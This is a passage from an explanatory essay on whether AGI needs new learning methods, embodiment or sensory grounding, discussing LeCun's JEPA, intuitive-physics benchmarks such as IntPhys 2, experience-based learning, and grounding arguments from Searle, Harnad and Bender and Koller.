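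That figure is hard to interpret. A researcher may have stepped in because the agent was pursuing a pointless experiment, or because it needed a password. The first would be a failure of judgement, while asking for a password is often good judgement. The intervention rate also covers only tasks that an AI classifier graded as successful. The published rates leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, where judgement matters most. So the figure shows that the agents still need steering on longer tasks, but not that they lack anything in particular.

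OpenAI says more clearly that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the text its agents produce. That small share may partly reflect what researchers are willing to delegate. A plan is also short compared with the code that carries it out, so planning would make up little of an agent's output even if the agent did all of it.

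The case for stakes is strongest when it comes to choosing worthwhile problems, because what is worthwhile depends on what someone cares about. But that someone need not be the person choosing. A good research assistant can pick questions that matter to her supervisor, or to patients with a disease she will never have. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to have, by March 2028, an automated researcher that can set its own research questions, so the company evidently thinks this can be trained. If experts think some years later that such a system's questions were worth asking, Haugeland's argument will have lost most of its force for AGI. His argument will look much stronger than it does now if the system keeps choosing easy questions that nobody needed answered, even after developers have rewarded it for better ones.

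## Is the missing part a different way of learning, with or without a body?

Several prominent researchers think that adding better memory and better rewards to a system that gets most of its knowledge by predicting human text will not produce AGI, because the problem is how the system learns. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks machines should learn from video by predicting something other than words or pixels. Richard Sutton and David Silver, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, want machines to learn from the results of their own actions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, focus more on how much a system learns from each example. All of them expect people to build machines that close the gap.

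### LeCun's case against predicting every detail

LeCun left Meta in November 2025, after twelve years as its chief AI scientist, and founded AMI Labs in Paris. According to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026), he told an audience at Sciences Po in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. His technical argument, set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), starts from a difference between text and the physical world.

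Text is discrete, so a language model can choose the next token from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 and give each one a probability, such as 40 per cent for "dog" and 30 per cent for "cat". The next frame of a video consists of millions of brightness values, which makes far too many possible frames for any model to give each one its own probability.

A simple video model instead predicts one frame and learns by reducing its average squared error. Suppose a pen is standing on its tip and is equally likely to fall left or right. A pixel on the left will be dark (0) if the pen lands there and white (1) if it doesn't. If the model predicts brightness *b*, its average error is

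½(*b* − 0)² + ½(*b* − 1)²

This is smallest when *b* is 0.5. The model therefore predicts grey on both sides, a blur of two half-pens that can never occur. LeCun adds that much of the detail in video, such as the fluttering of individual leaves, is noise, and that a model trained to predict all of it wastes capacity.

Blur is no longer a serious problem, because today's video generators produce one possible future instead of averaging several. Google DeepMind's Genie 4 generates photorealistic scenes that stay consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*. The objection about wasted capacity still applies, since a model could draw every leaf correctly and fail to predict that a branch will break.

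LeCun also argues that errors accumulate in generated text. If each token has an independent probability *e* of taking an answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With one error per thousand tokens, an answer of 10,000 tokens would have about one chance in 22,000 of staying correct. But reasoning models now solve hard problems in answers of this length. The formula holds only if errors are independent and permanent, and they are not, because a model can notice a mistake and correct it.

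### How JEPA works

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input. A JEPA predicts the embedding of what comes next rather than the pixels. Suppose a video shows a ball rolling behind a tree on a windy day, and the training program hides the part where the ball comes out.

1. A network called the context encoder turns the visible part of the video into an embedding.
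2. A target encoder does the same for the hidden part.
3. A predictor uses the first embedding to predict the second. It may also receive an action, such as a push.
4. The training algorithm measures how far the prediction is from the actual embedding and adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to reduce the distance.

The error, in a simplified form of the formula that Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, use, is

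error = *d*(*p*(*f*(*x*), *a*), *g*(*y*))

*x* is the visible part, *y* the hidden part, *f* and *g* the two encoders, *p* the predictor, *a* the action and *d* the distance. The formula doesn't reward drawing the scene, so the encoders can omit the leaves and keep the ball.

They could also leave out everything. If both encoders gave every video the same embedding, the prediction would always be right but the system would have learned nothing, which researchers call collapse. Meta's V-JEPA, a version for video, avoids this by using a slowly updated copy of the context encoder as the target encoder. Another solution adds a penalty when the embeddings of different inputs bunch together.

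To plan, the system encodes the present scene and a picture of the goal. It runs many possible sequences of actions through the predictor and carries out the start of the one it predicts will end closest to the goal. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that a robot running V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never seen on command.

There is some evidence that predicting embeddings works better than reconstructing the picture. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), the model that predicted embeddings produced frames closer to the real ones in all four test conditions, including unfamiliar conditions. But success at a task doesn't prove that a model predicts well. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) found models that earned high rewards although their predictions went wrong within a few steps, possibly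 because the parts that choose actions had compensated for the errors. A JEPA that learns to predict first and plans afterwards can't compensate in this way.

### What AMI Labs has shown so far

LeCun wants his company, AMI Labs, to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan (Fortune, 2025). It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*.

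The published research is much smaller in scale. LeWorldModel, by LeCun, Lucas Maes and colleagues, has about 15 million weights and learns directly from pixels. According to French Tech Journal, it plans up to 48 times faster than systems built on large pretrained models. Its simulated tasks include moving between two rooms and pushing a block into position. French Tech Journal also describes H-JEPA, which plans at several levels of abstraction at once, much as a traveller decides to catch a train before deciding which foot to move first.

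The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that AMI Labs had announced no product or timetable as of September 2026, and that its co-founder Michael Rabbat said it was still researching and building. FutureSearch's median forecast for a first public release is May 2028, and it gives a 15 per cent chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a real benchmark by 2028. The results suggest that JEPAs plan efficiently in small worlds, but the step from there to human-level intelligence has been argued for, not demonstrated.

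### Does a child see more data than a model reads?

LeCun often supports that argument with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day. The two optic nerves together have about two million fibres, and LeCun assumes that each fibre carries about one byte a second, which makes 2 megabytes a second.

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

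Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on about 15 trillion tokens, or 6 × 10¹³ bytes at four bytes per token. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to read it all. LeCun estimates that a child's eyes take in about twice as much data in four years, and concludes that a machine can't reach human-level intelligence from text alone.

However, most of what the eyes send is redundant. One moment looks much like the next, the two eyes see nearly the same thing, and a child sees the same kitchen thousands of times. Raw high-definition video takes about 1.5 billion bits a second, but streaming services send about 5 million, roughly 300 times less, with little visible loss. The retina has already compressed its signal, so the same factor doesn't apply to the optic nerve. But if only one byte in a hundred were new, the child's total would drop to about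 10¹² bytes, well below the model's. Text is also redundant, but far less so.

A much lower estimate comes from Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they calculate that people type, speak and play games at only about 10 bits a second. A child learning at that rate would take in 72 megabytes in four years. People may not learn at the same rate as they act, but the estimate shows how much the total depends on what one counts.

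LeCun replies that redundancy is an advantage, because a system that learns by predicting one part of its data from another needs repeated patterns. This is true, but it also undermines the calculation, since a large number of bytes doesn't show that there is much to learn. A hundred hours of video of a white wall is extremely redundant, and a system would learn almost nothing from it. People blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still reason as well as anyone else, so general intelligence can't depend on it.

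V-JEPA 2 is a more direct test of the argument. Its training data included over 1.73 million hours of video, more than 100 times as much as a four-year-old has seen. If the amount of data mattered most, the model should do at least as well as a small child at predicting how objects behave.

### IntPhys 2 and the ball that should have stopped

Babies look longer at events that violate their expectations, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and psychologists use this to find out what babies know about objects. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method for machines, using 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each, made with a video game engine. The videos test whether a system knows that objects still exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and can't pass through each other.

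Each scene has four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick in the way, and the ball either changes course or carries straight on. Carrying straight on is impossible only when the brick is there, so a system can't succeed by learning that one kind of movement looks odd.

For models that predict video, the researchers used prediction error to measure surprise, assuming the error would be larger for impossible events. They asked language models whether the video was plausible. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

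| System | What training makes it do | Original IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2, held-out videos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Predict embeddings | 98.3 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Predict embeddings | 87.2 | 56.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Fill in missing pixels | 59.4 | 53.5 |
| Cosmos-4B | Predict compressed video | 85.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Predict text, with video as input | 56.4 | 56.1 |
| People | – | – | 92.4 |

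LeCun's architecture looked like a breakthrough on the original test, which used simple scenes, but V-JEPA 2, which uses that architecture, did no better than a language model on the newer IntPhys 2. The held-out set has only 344 videos, so even if they were all independent, a system that guessed would often score up to five percentage points above or below 50%. Some of the difficulty may be memory, since objects stay hidden for longer in IntPhys 2 and the models handle only a few frames at a time.

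The original result may also have been misleading. *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* reports tests of V-JEPA on altered versions of the old videos. The model's prediction error should have risen when the researchers turned the videos upside down or ran them backwards, because gravity and momentum then look wrong. Instead it rose when they swapped left and right, which breaks no physical law. On another set of videos, the model reacted as it should.

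Hristov and colleagues found a similar problem in November 2026. They showed V-JEPA 2 a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In both cases, the model's prediction error, or "surprise", was higher when the ball stopped than when it fell through, even though a ball should stop on a solid platform. The researchers' threshold for calling an event impossible wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of the possible events, including every normal landing.

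They also trained a simple classifier to read the answer directly from the embeddings. It scored 57.9 per cent on the IntPhys 2 videos, compared with 49.2 per cent for a model trained to fill in pixels. This is a different test from the one in the table, so it doesn't show progress since 2025. The three researchers are at secondary schools and their preprint is recent, but they have published their code. Their result gives LeCun modest support, because predicting embeddings preserved more information about physics than predicting pixels did, but it doesn't suggest that watching a lot of video is enough.

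*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a different kind of video would help. The researchers trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras that three small children wore on their heads, and it scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2. They measured 52 per cent for V-JEPA 2, which was trained on 1.73 million hours of video, and 54 per cent for a model trained on 128 hours of online tutorials. Neither more video nor more childlike video made much difference, although 472 hours is a small part of what a child sees.

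Su and colleagues suspect that the models lack information about movement. When a child turns her head, her view of the room shifts, and she knows she caused it. A model given only the video has to infer whether the room or the camera moved. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it would support the view that a learner has to act.

### Sutton and Silver on learning from consequences

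Sutton told Patel in 2025 that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen. Take hospital records in which doctors chose treatment A for 70 per cent of patients and treatment B for the rest. A cures 40 per cent of those who get it, and B cures 60 per cent. A system that imitates the doctors will cure

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 46%

of its patients. A system that tries both and learns from the results will settle on B and cure 60 per cent. It could also discover a treatment that no doctor had tried, which the imitator would have no reason to choose.

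Silver led the development of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that it estimated a human would have chosen one time in 10,000. Its successor, AlphaZero, used no human games and became even stronger.

In their essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that AI should learn this way in general, and that high-quality human data is running out. They propose four changes:

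- **Streams.** An agent should learn over months or years, instead of starting again with each conversation.
- **Actions and observations.** It should act on the world through computers, instruments or robots, as well as through dialogue.
- **Grounded rewards.** Its rewards should come from what happens. A person who rates a cake recipe by reading it is only guessing, whereas someone who eats the cake knows.
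- **Planning from experience.** It should reason with a world model that it has checked against results, since human ways of thinking can be wrong. An agent trained to imitate people from a thousand years ago would have repeated their physics.

An agent that helps someone get fit might receive rewards based on heart rate, sleep and steps, with the user's satisfaction adjusting how much each measurement counts. This partly answers the problem of judgement, but it doesn't help much when the user can't tell a good result from a bad one.

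Companies already use reinforcement learning, so the proposal departs less from current practice than it sounds. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a mathematics system that trained on about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million of its own, using a program that checked each step. Learning from continuous streams of experience would be a bigger change, and it runs into catastrophic forgetting.

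Learning from results can also be slow. A pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit of information, even if the attempt took a week, while text gives the learner feedback on every word. This is one reason companies train on text first.

Current models do benefit from seeing the results of their actions when those results come quickly. *PhysMent* (2026) let seven language models run trials in a physics simulator before answering questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 29.5 to 66.7 per cent as its limit went up to 20 rounds of trials. GPT-5.5's best score, 51.4 per cent, came with a limit of five rounds, so more trials don't always help. The experiment supports Sutton and Silver's point that an agent learns things from the consequences of its actions that it does not learn from text, but it also shows that a model trained mostly by imitation can use those consequences without any change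 to its weights.

### Sutskever and Chollet on learning from less

Sutskever, who helped start the race to build bigger models, now says that 2020 to 2025 was "the age of scaling" and that AI is returning to an age of research (quoted in Transformer). In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he said the fundamental problem is that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared a competitive programming student who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He said the second student will probably have the better career, and that today's models are like an extreme version of the first.

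Driving is often used to illustrate that people need less practice than AI, but the comparison is unfair. According to Transformer, Florida requires learners to spend 50 supervised hours at the wheel, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. A learner averaging 30 miles an hour would drive 1,500 miles in those 50 hours, so Waymo's cars have driven over 130,000 times as far. But Waymo's cars may have driven much farther than they needed to in order to learn, and the learner had about 16 years of practice at seeing and moving before she started.

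Amodei argued in his interview with Patel that pretraining does for models part of what evolution did for people, so only part of it should be compared to one person's experience. Sutskever answers that evolution may have prepared people to see and walk but hardly to program, and they learn programming from few examples too. This suggests that people have a better general way of learning than models do.

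The size of the human genome gives some support to Sutskever's view that what's missing is a learning method. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, or 750 megabytes in total. A large model's weights take up hundreds of times as much space, so evolution can't have stored anything like the contents of a pretrained model in the genome. It could have stored a very good learning method, since that may take little space. Sutskever has not said publicly what his own method would be.

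Some of the inefficiency comes from ordinary design choices. In the BabyLM Challenge of 2023, researchers trained models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by early adolescence. On the contest's language tests, the winning entries, which were transformers like today's language models, outscored models trained on trillions of words. The result shows that current models use far more data than some skills require, though grammar is easier to learn from text than physics or programming.

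Chollet made efficiency part of the definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). If some terms are left out, his formula is the average over many tasks of

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

In Chollet's view, two students who get the same mark are not equally intelligent if one needed ten hours of study and the other a thousand. He argues that a developer can give a system any level of skill at a known task by supplying enough data or built-in knowledge. His ARC puzzles are meant to prevent this by being new each time and requiring only basic ideas, such as counting and the persistence of objects.

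His remedy is to combine neural networks with a search for programs. Given a puzzle, the system tries short programs and keeps those that reproduce all the examples. Trying every program is impractical, since 100 possible instructions at each of ten steps give 10²⁰ programs. If a neural network can narrow the choice to three instructions at each step, there are only 59,049. A program that fits the examples can then solve new cases exactly, so the system doesn't need thousands of examples.

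Astra often needed fewer moves than people on ARC-AGI-3, which is hard to reconcile with this account. The model learned efficiently within each game, but Chollet's formula also counts everything Astra absorbed in training, which would make its score tiny. People would also score lower if the formula counted the trial and error of evolution. Nobody has a convincing way to measure training and evolution on one scale, so the formula is more useful for explaining the disagreement than for settling it.

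### The reply from continued scaling

Supporters of scaling can point to a series of failed predictions by sceptics. In January 2022 LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. About a year later, language models were answering such questions correctly. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports full marks on the theory paper of the International Physics Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. A sceptic who expected errors to pile up in long answers would not have predicted that score.

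Models are weaker at visual physics. In *WorldBench* (2026), the best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly answered 49.7 per cent of the questions about physical events in video. In *TriPhysBench* (2026), a newer test, Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest mean score for correct answers among six models, at 0.50. The two tests differ, so these figures don't show that progress has stopped. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *QuantiPhy* that models do poorly because they rely more on memorised knowledge than on the video. A system can therefore know the laws of collision but fail to notice that a ball in a video went through a brick.

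There is still too little evidence to say whether ordinary engineering will raise scores on IntPhys 2, as Khoja and Hiscott thought it might. According to Meta's *Leaderboard*, scores on the held-out videos count only if developers submit their answers to Meta, which keeps the solutions private. A score near 90 per cent from a scaled-up language model would be strong evidence against LeCun's view.

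Models that generate whole scenes, an approach LeCun considers a mistake, are also improving. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) says that the company's model gets better with more computing power, a trend the company expects to continue. According to Inc. Russia, the company Odyssey reports that its Odyssey-3 model averages 63.4 points on Physics-IQ Verified, a test of how realistically a model continues a video. Both claims come from the companies, and continuing a video realistically doesn't prove that a model could spot an impossible continuation.

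Developers are also starting to combine the alternatives with mainstream methods. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) describes an open model from a university in Abu Dhabi that predicts an internal representation, as LeCun recommends, and then reconstructs the picture so that people can check it. Language models already learn by reinforcement, and they can write and test programs much as Chollet proposes. If developers can add these remedies to existing systems one at a time, the "different way of learning" will turn out to be a set of missing functions. Sutskever's complaint that models learn too little from each example is the hardest to answer this way, because nobody knows which part to add.

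### Whether any of these views requires a body

LeCun's proposal does not require a body. A JEPA needs sensory data and, for planning, a record of actions and their effects, but simple simulations supplied both for LeWorldModel. Silver and Sutton require an agent that acts, but they count work on a computer as action, so a program that runs experiments through a laboratory's software would qualify. Sutskever thinks the problem is the learning method and does not propose a body as the solution.

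Chollet's 2019 measure of intelligence applies to anything that learns, and his puzzles need no body. But in an earlier essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he doubted that a human brain placed in the body of an octopus would survive for long. He meant that a mind is adapted to a particular body and surroundings. This makes intelligence depend on its circumstances, but an AI system's circumstances could be entirely digital.

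Su and colleagues' suggestion that children learn physics from their own movements comes closest to giving the body a necessary role, and it can be tested. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same head-camera video and give one of them a record of how the child moved. BabyView, a collection of such videos with motion-sensor readings, would allow a first attempt. If the copy with the record did much better on IntPhys 2, movement would matter for learning physics. The model would still have learned from someone else's body, so a further experiment would have to let it choose the movements itself.

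## Do words and concepts need senses to have meaning?

A physics test can show that a model cannot tell whether a ball should stop at a brick, but no such test measures the problem raised by an older objection to machines. According to this objection, a system given only words does not know what any of them are about, however well it uses them. In its training text, "brick" appears near "wall" and "mortar", but nothing links the word to an actual brick. Philosophers call the missing link grounding, the connection between a symbol or internal state and the thing in the world that it is about.

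### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in a 1990 paper. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every character she looks up is defined by other characters, which she then has to look up too. An adult might eventually work out the meanings, as scholars have deciphered dead languages, because she already has a language and knows what people tend to talk about. In Harnad's harder version, she is learning Chinese as her first language, and she can only keep going from characters to more characters, which Mollo and Millière call the symbolic "merry-go-round" in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023).

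Harnad asked how the meaning of symbols could belong to a system itself rather than being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024). The rain symbol in a weather app, for example, means rain only because people read it that way.

Not every word needs its own link to the world. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then pick one out the first time she sees it. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, models a dictionary as a network of words that define other words, to find how few a learner must already know to learn the rest from definitions. His group later put the minimum at about 1 per cent of the dictionary. On this view, a learner can get the meanings of nearly all words from language, but must get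 the first ones another way, almost certainly through the ability to pick out things by seeing, touching and handling them.

The argument depends on the premise that relations among symbols never determine what any symbol refers to. Harnad proposed connecting symbols to neural networks that learn to sort sensory input into categories. He didn't conclude that machines can't have meaning, and his proposal makes grounding an engineering problem, though one that requires sensors.

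### The man in the Chinese room

Harnad built on a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back. His answers are so good that they take him for a native speaker, though he understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer running a program follows rules in the same way, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

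One reply is that the whole room understands Chinese and the man is only a part of it. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rule book and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) recounts how Searle extended the argument to neural networks. He imagined a "Chinese gym" full of people who carry out the steps together, and argued that neither they nor the gym would understand Chinese.

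The robot reply is more directly about the senses. Suppose engineers put the computer inside a robot with cameras and arms, so that the character for "hamburger" comes up when the robot sees one. Searle answered that the cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) puts it. The man in the room would receive extra characters, some of which happen to come from a camera, and send out others that move an arm.

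Searle's premise is that handling symbols by their shape never produces meaning, whatever the symbols are connected to. People who think AI needs senses therefore can't use his argument, because if it works, senses don't help either. Harnad saw this and objected that a camera doesn't handle symbols. It converts light into signals, which the man in Searle's Chinese room can't do by following rules, so someone who did everything a robot with a camera does would have to see.

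Searle's critics also compare the man in the room to a single neuron, which nobody expects to understand Chinese. Searle would find this reply absurd, and no experiment can settle the disagreement, because he stipulates that the room's answers are perfect.

### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a prediction about performance. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who chat through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns of the messages well enough to predict each reply. One day it cuts the cable and takes the place of one of the speakers.

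The octopus handles small talk well. When the woman at the other end describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can reply with the kind of praise her earlier inventions received. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't give a useful answer because it doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually something outside language. They argued that text contains only the words, so a system trained on text alone has no way to learn meaning. They gave the bear question to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and it produced nonsense.

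Current models give sensible advice about bears. A defender can fairly answer that the internet is full of such advice, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people. But that means the octopus failed because it had too little language to learn from, and a person who has never met a bear also gets her advice from other people's words. The prediction is then only that models will fail in situations that no text covers. The definition is unaffected, since Bender and Koller can say that good advice about bears is still only form.

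### Thinking about things one has never met

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), David Chalmers argues against the general claim that thought needs senses. He discusses the medieval philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created floating in the air with no sensation and held that he would still know that he existed. Chalmers argues that such a "pure thinker" could also think about mathematics. If so, having no senses does not by itself rule out thought. But a pure thinker who has received nothing from outside would seem to have no way to think about bricks in particular.

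Mollo and Millière base their case on the fact that a language model does receive something from outside. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that the dispute about meaning concerns only one, reference. They then apply a philosophical theory of reference with two conditions. For a state to refer to a thing, it must carry information about that thing because of a causal link to it, and evolution, learning or design must have shaped the state to carry that information. A smoke alarm meets both conditions. Smoke sets it off, and its designers chose the sensor for that reason, so when shower steam sets it off, people call that a false alarm.

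A language model is causally linked to bricks through people who saw them and wrote the text that shaped the model's weights. The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and text is often wrong about the world. Mollo and Millière therefore base much of their argument on later training with human feedback, in which raters favour true answers and so give the model's internal states the function of representing the world accurately. They conclude that a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

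People often refer to things through other people's words. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, but we can talk about him because a chain of speakers and books connects us to him. Harnad could answer that such borrowing works only because we have grounded words like "man" and "teacher" ourselves. Mollo and Millière disagree with him about whether every thinker needs some words that rest on first-hand contact. Another problem is that raters reward what looks true to them, so training may shape a model's states more to please raters than to track bricks.

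A less philosophical reply is that text is an indirect record of what other people perceived. For example, writers mention some cities together because they are close to each other. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the internal states of Llama 2, a language model. The record leaves out what people don't bother to write down, and researchers can look for those omissions without first agreeing on what meaning is.

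### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept that intelligence needs grounding but deny that grounding needs a body. Their first premise is that an agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can make predictions, understands causes, and learns from experience.

| Property | Does it need grounding? | Why it does not need a body |
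|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes, because symbols alone do not rank one outcome above another | A goal in a digital world could be as demanding as survival |
| Prediction | No, because language models predict text from its statistics | A program can learn to predict any digital signal |
| Understanding causes | Yes, because the agent has to act and see what changes | The environment needs consistent rules but need not be physical |
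| Learning from experience | Yes, because something outside the agent has to tell good results from bad | Programs have mastered chess and Go by trial and error |

Since a digital environment can supply the grounding for all of these, they conclude that a body is unnecessary. Their example is an agent that runs on a server and has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It can write files, build its own tools and sell small programs over the internet. A human helper moves money and gets past bot checks, but only on the agent's instructions.

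Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as "spatial presence in the physical world", which makes their conclusion easier to reach than it should be. Bricks and servers have spatial presence too. They answer the objection about servers by saying that a computer's physical form does not affect what it computes, but the same is true of the program that controls a robot, which could run on a different chip. People who think AI needs a body mean more than taking up space. Fellous and colleagues emphasize the loop of sensing and acting, even with a simulated body, and Ma and Narayanan require such a loop too. The two sides therefore agree on more than their papers' titles suggest, though Fellous and colleagues also include the constraints of a bodily form, which the agent on the server lacks.

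The four properties come from five established definitions of intelligence, including Chollet's. Even a very simple program can have all four. A program that learns noughts and crosses by reinforcement has a goal, predicts its opponent's moves, finds out which of its own moves lead to losing, and improves with practice. The properties must therefore come in degrees, so showing that an agent without a body can have each of them does not show that it can have them to the degree humans do.

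AGI has to match people at ordinary cognitive tasks, such as telling whether a stack of plates will fall. It therefore needs physical intuition, even if Ma and Narayanan are right that intelligence in general does not, since an agent could master a world that has no physics. They think such intuition could be learned from images and sound with enough data, but they allow that embodied experience "may be the only tractable way" to get it, and they expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems. Their argument is therefore compatible with building a robot as a practical route to AGI.

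They also say that interaction solves the Chinese room problem, but they do not address Searle's answer to the robot reply, which was aimed at exactly this argument.

### What people born blind know about colour

If understanding a concept requires the relevant sense, people blind from birth should have a poor grasp of colour. The philosopher John Locke expected roughly that. He thought a blind man might learn that marigolds are yellow but wouldn't understand colour.

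Judy Kim and colleagues (2021) found almost the reverse. Blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to give "yellow" for bananas or "red" for stop signs. But both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. Barratt, who described the study for the British Psychological Society, notes that blind people also drew such conclusions about completely new objects, and that they had almost certainly learned to do this from language.

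*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* tested this kind of reasoning in more detail. Nineteen people blind from birth and 59 sighted people estimated how many colours 60 kinds of object would have. For half of the objects, such as a fairytale book or fruit sweets, being colourful serves a purpose. For the other half, such as an instruction manual or painkillers, it is irrelevant or distracting. The two groups' estimates were highly correlated, and both groups estimated more colours for the objects in the first half. A text-only version of GPT-4 gave similar though not identical estimates. The researchers propose that people work out what unseen objects look like from what the objects are for.

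Blind people's knowledge of appearance has limits. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to group them. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age also thought of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did.

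Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge comes directly from what sighted people say. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis argue in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors* (2019) that sighted people's language gives blind people little help in learning the colours of animals. Their claim is compatible with the studies of reasoning, since someone can work out that all polar bears are the same colour without hearing which colour.

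Blindness is also an imperfect stand-in for having no senses, because blind people can still hear, touch things and walk around them. Speed, Poort and colleagues asked 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate how strongly words call up each of six senses, and found signs that touch makes up for missing sight in blind people's concepts. The research shows that a person can understand colour without seeing it, but not what would be left if every sense were missing, and nobody in that position has ever been able to take part in a study.

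### Colour relations in text

Language models trained only on text come closer to that condition. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared how such models represent colour words with a standard map that arranges colours by how similar they look to people. The two matched to a significant degree, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. So text contains some information about how colours relate, such as that orange lies between red and yellow, perhaps because people write about reddish and yellowish oranges but never about reddish greens.

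Text also records what colours suggest to people. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, note that many people blind from birth share sighted people's association of red with hot and blue with cold. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, cite that work as evidence that models can reproduce human ratings even on a subject as sensory as colour. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* reports that GPT-4's estimates correlate strongly with human ratings, but GPT-4's training also included images, so the result doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone.

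A model's answers match people's less well where there is less text to learn from. Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* describes surveys in which people matched colours to made-up words and abstract concepts. Adults with and without colour blindness gave very similar answers. GPT's answers were consistent from one run to the next but differed considerably from both groups'. One would expect this if a model knows colour from what people have written, since nobody has written about the colour of a word that didn't exist. The agreement between the two human groups shows less than it seems to about whether people need to see colour to make these matches, because most colour-blind people see many colours.

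### Rating flowers for smell

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of what text leaves out. It uses 4,442 English words that thousands of people had already rated in two earlier projects. Seven of the rating scales measure qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture something is. Six others measure how much people experience the thing through each sense, including sensations inside the body, and five measure how much they experience it through actions of the foot, hand, mouth, torso or head. A flower, for instance, gets a rating for smell and another for hand movements.

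The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini, the leading chatbots in 2023 and early 2024. They gave the models the same instructions as the human raters, except that they asked how much "human beings" experience each thing, because the models kept replying that they had no body.

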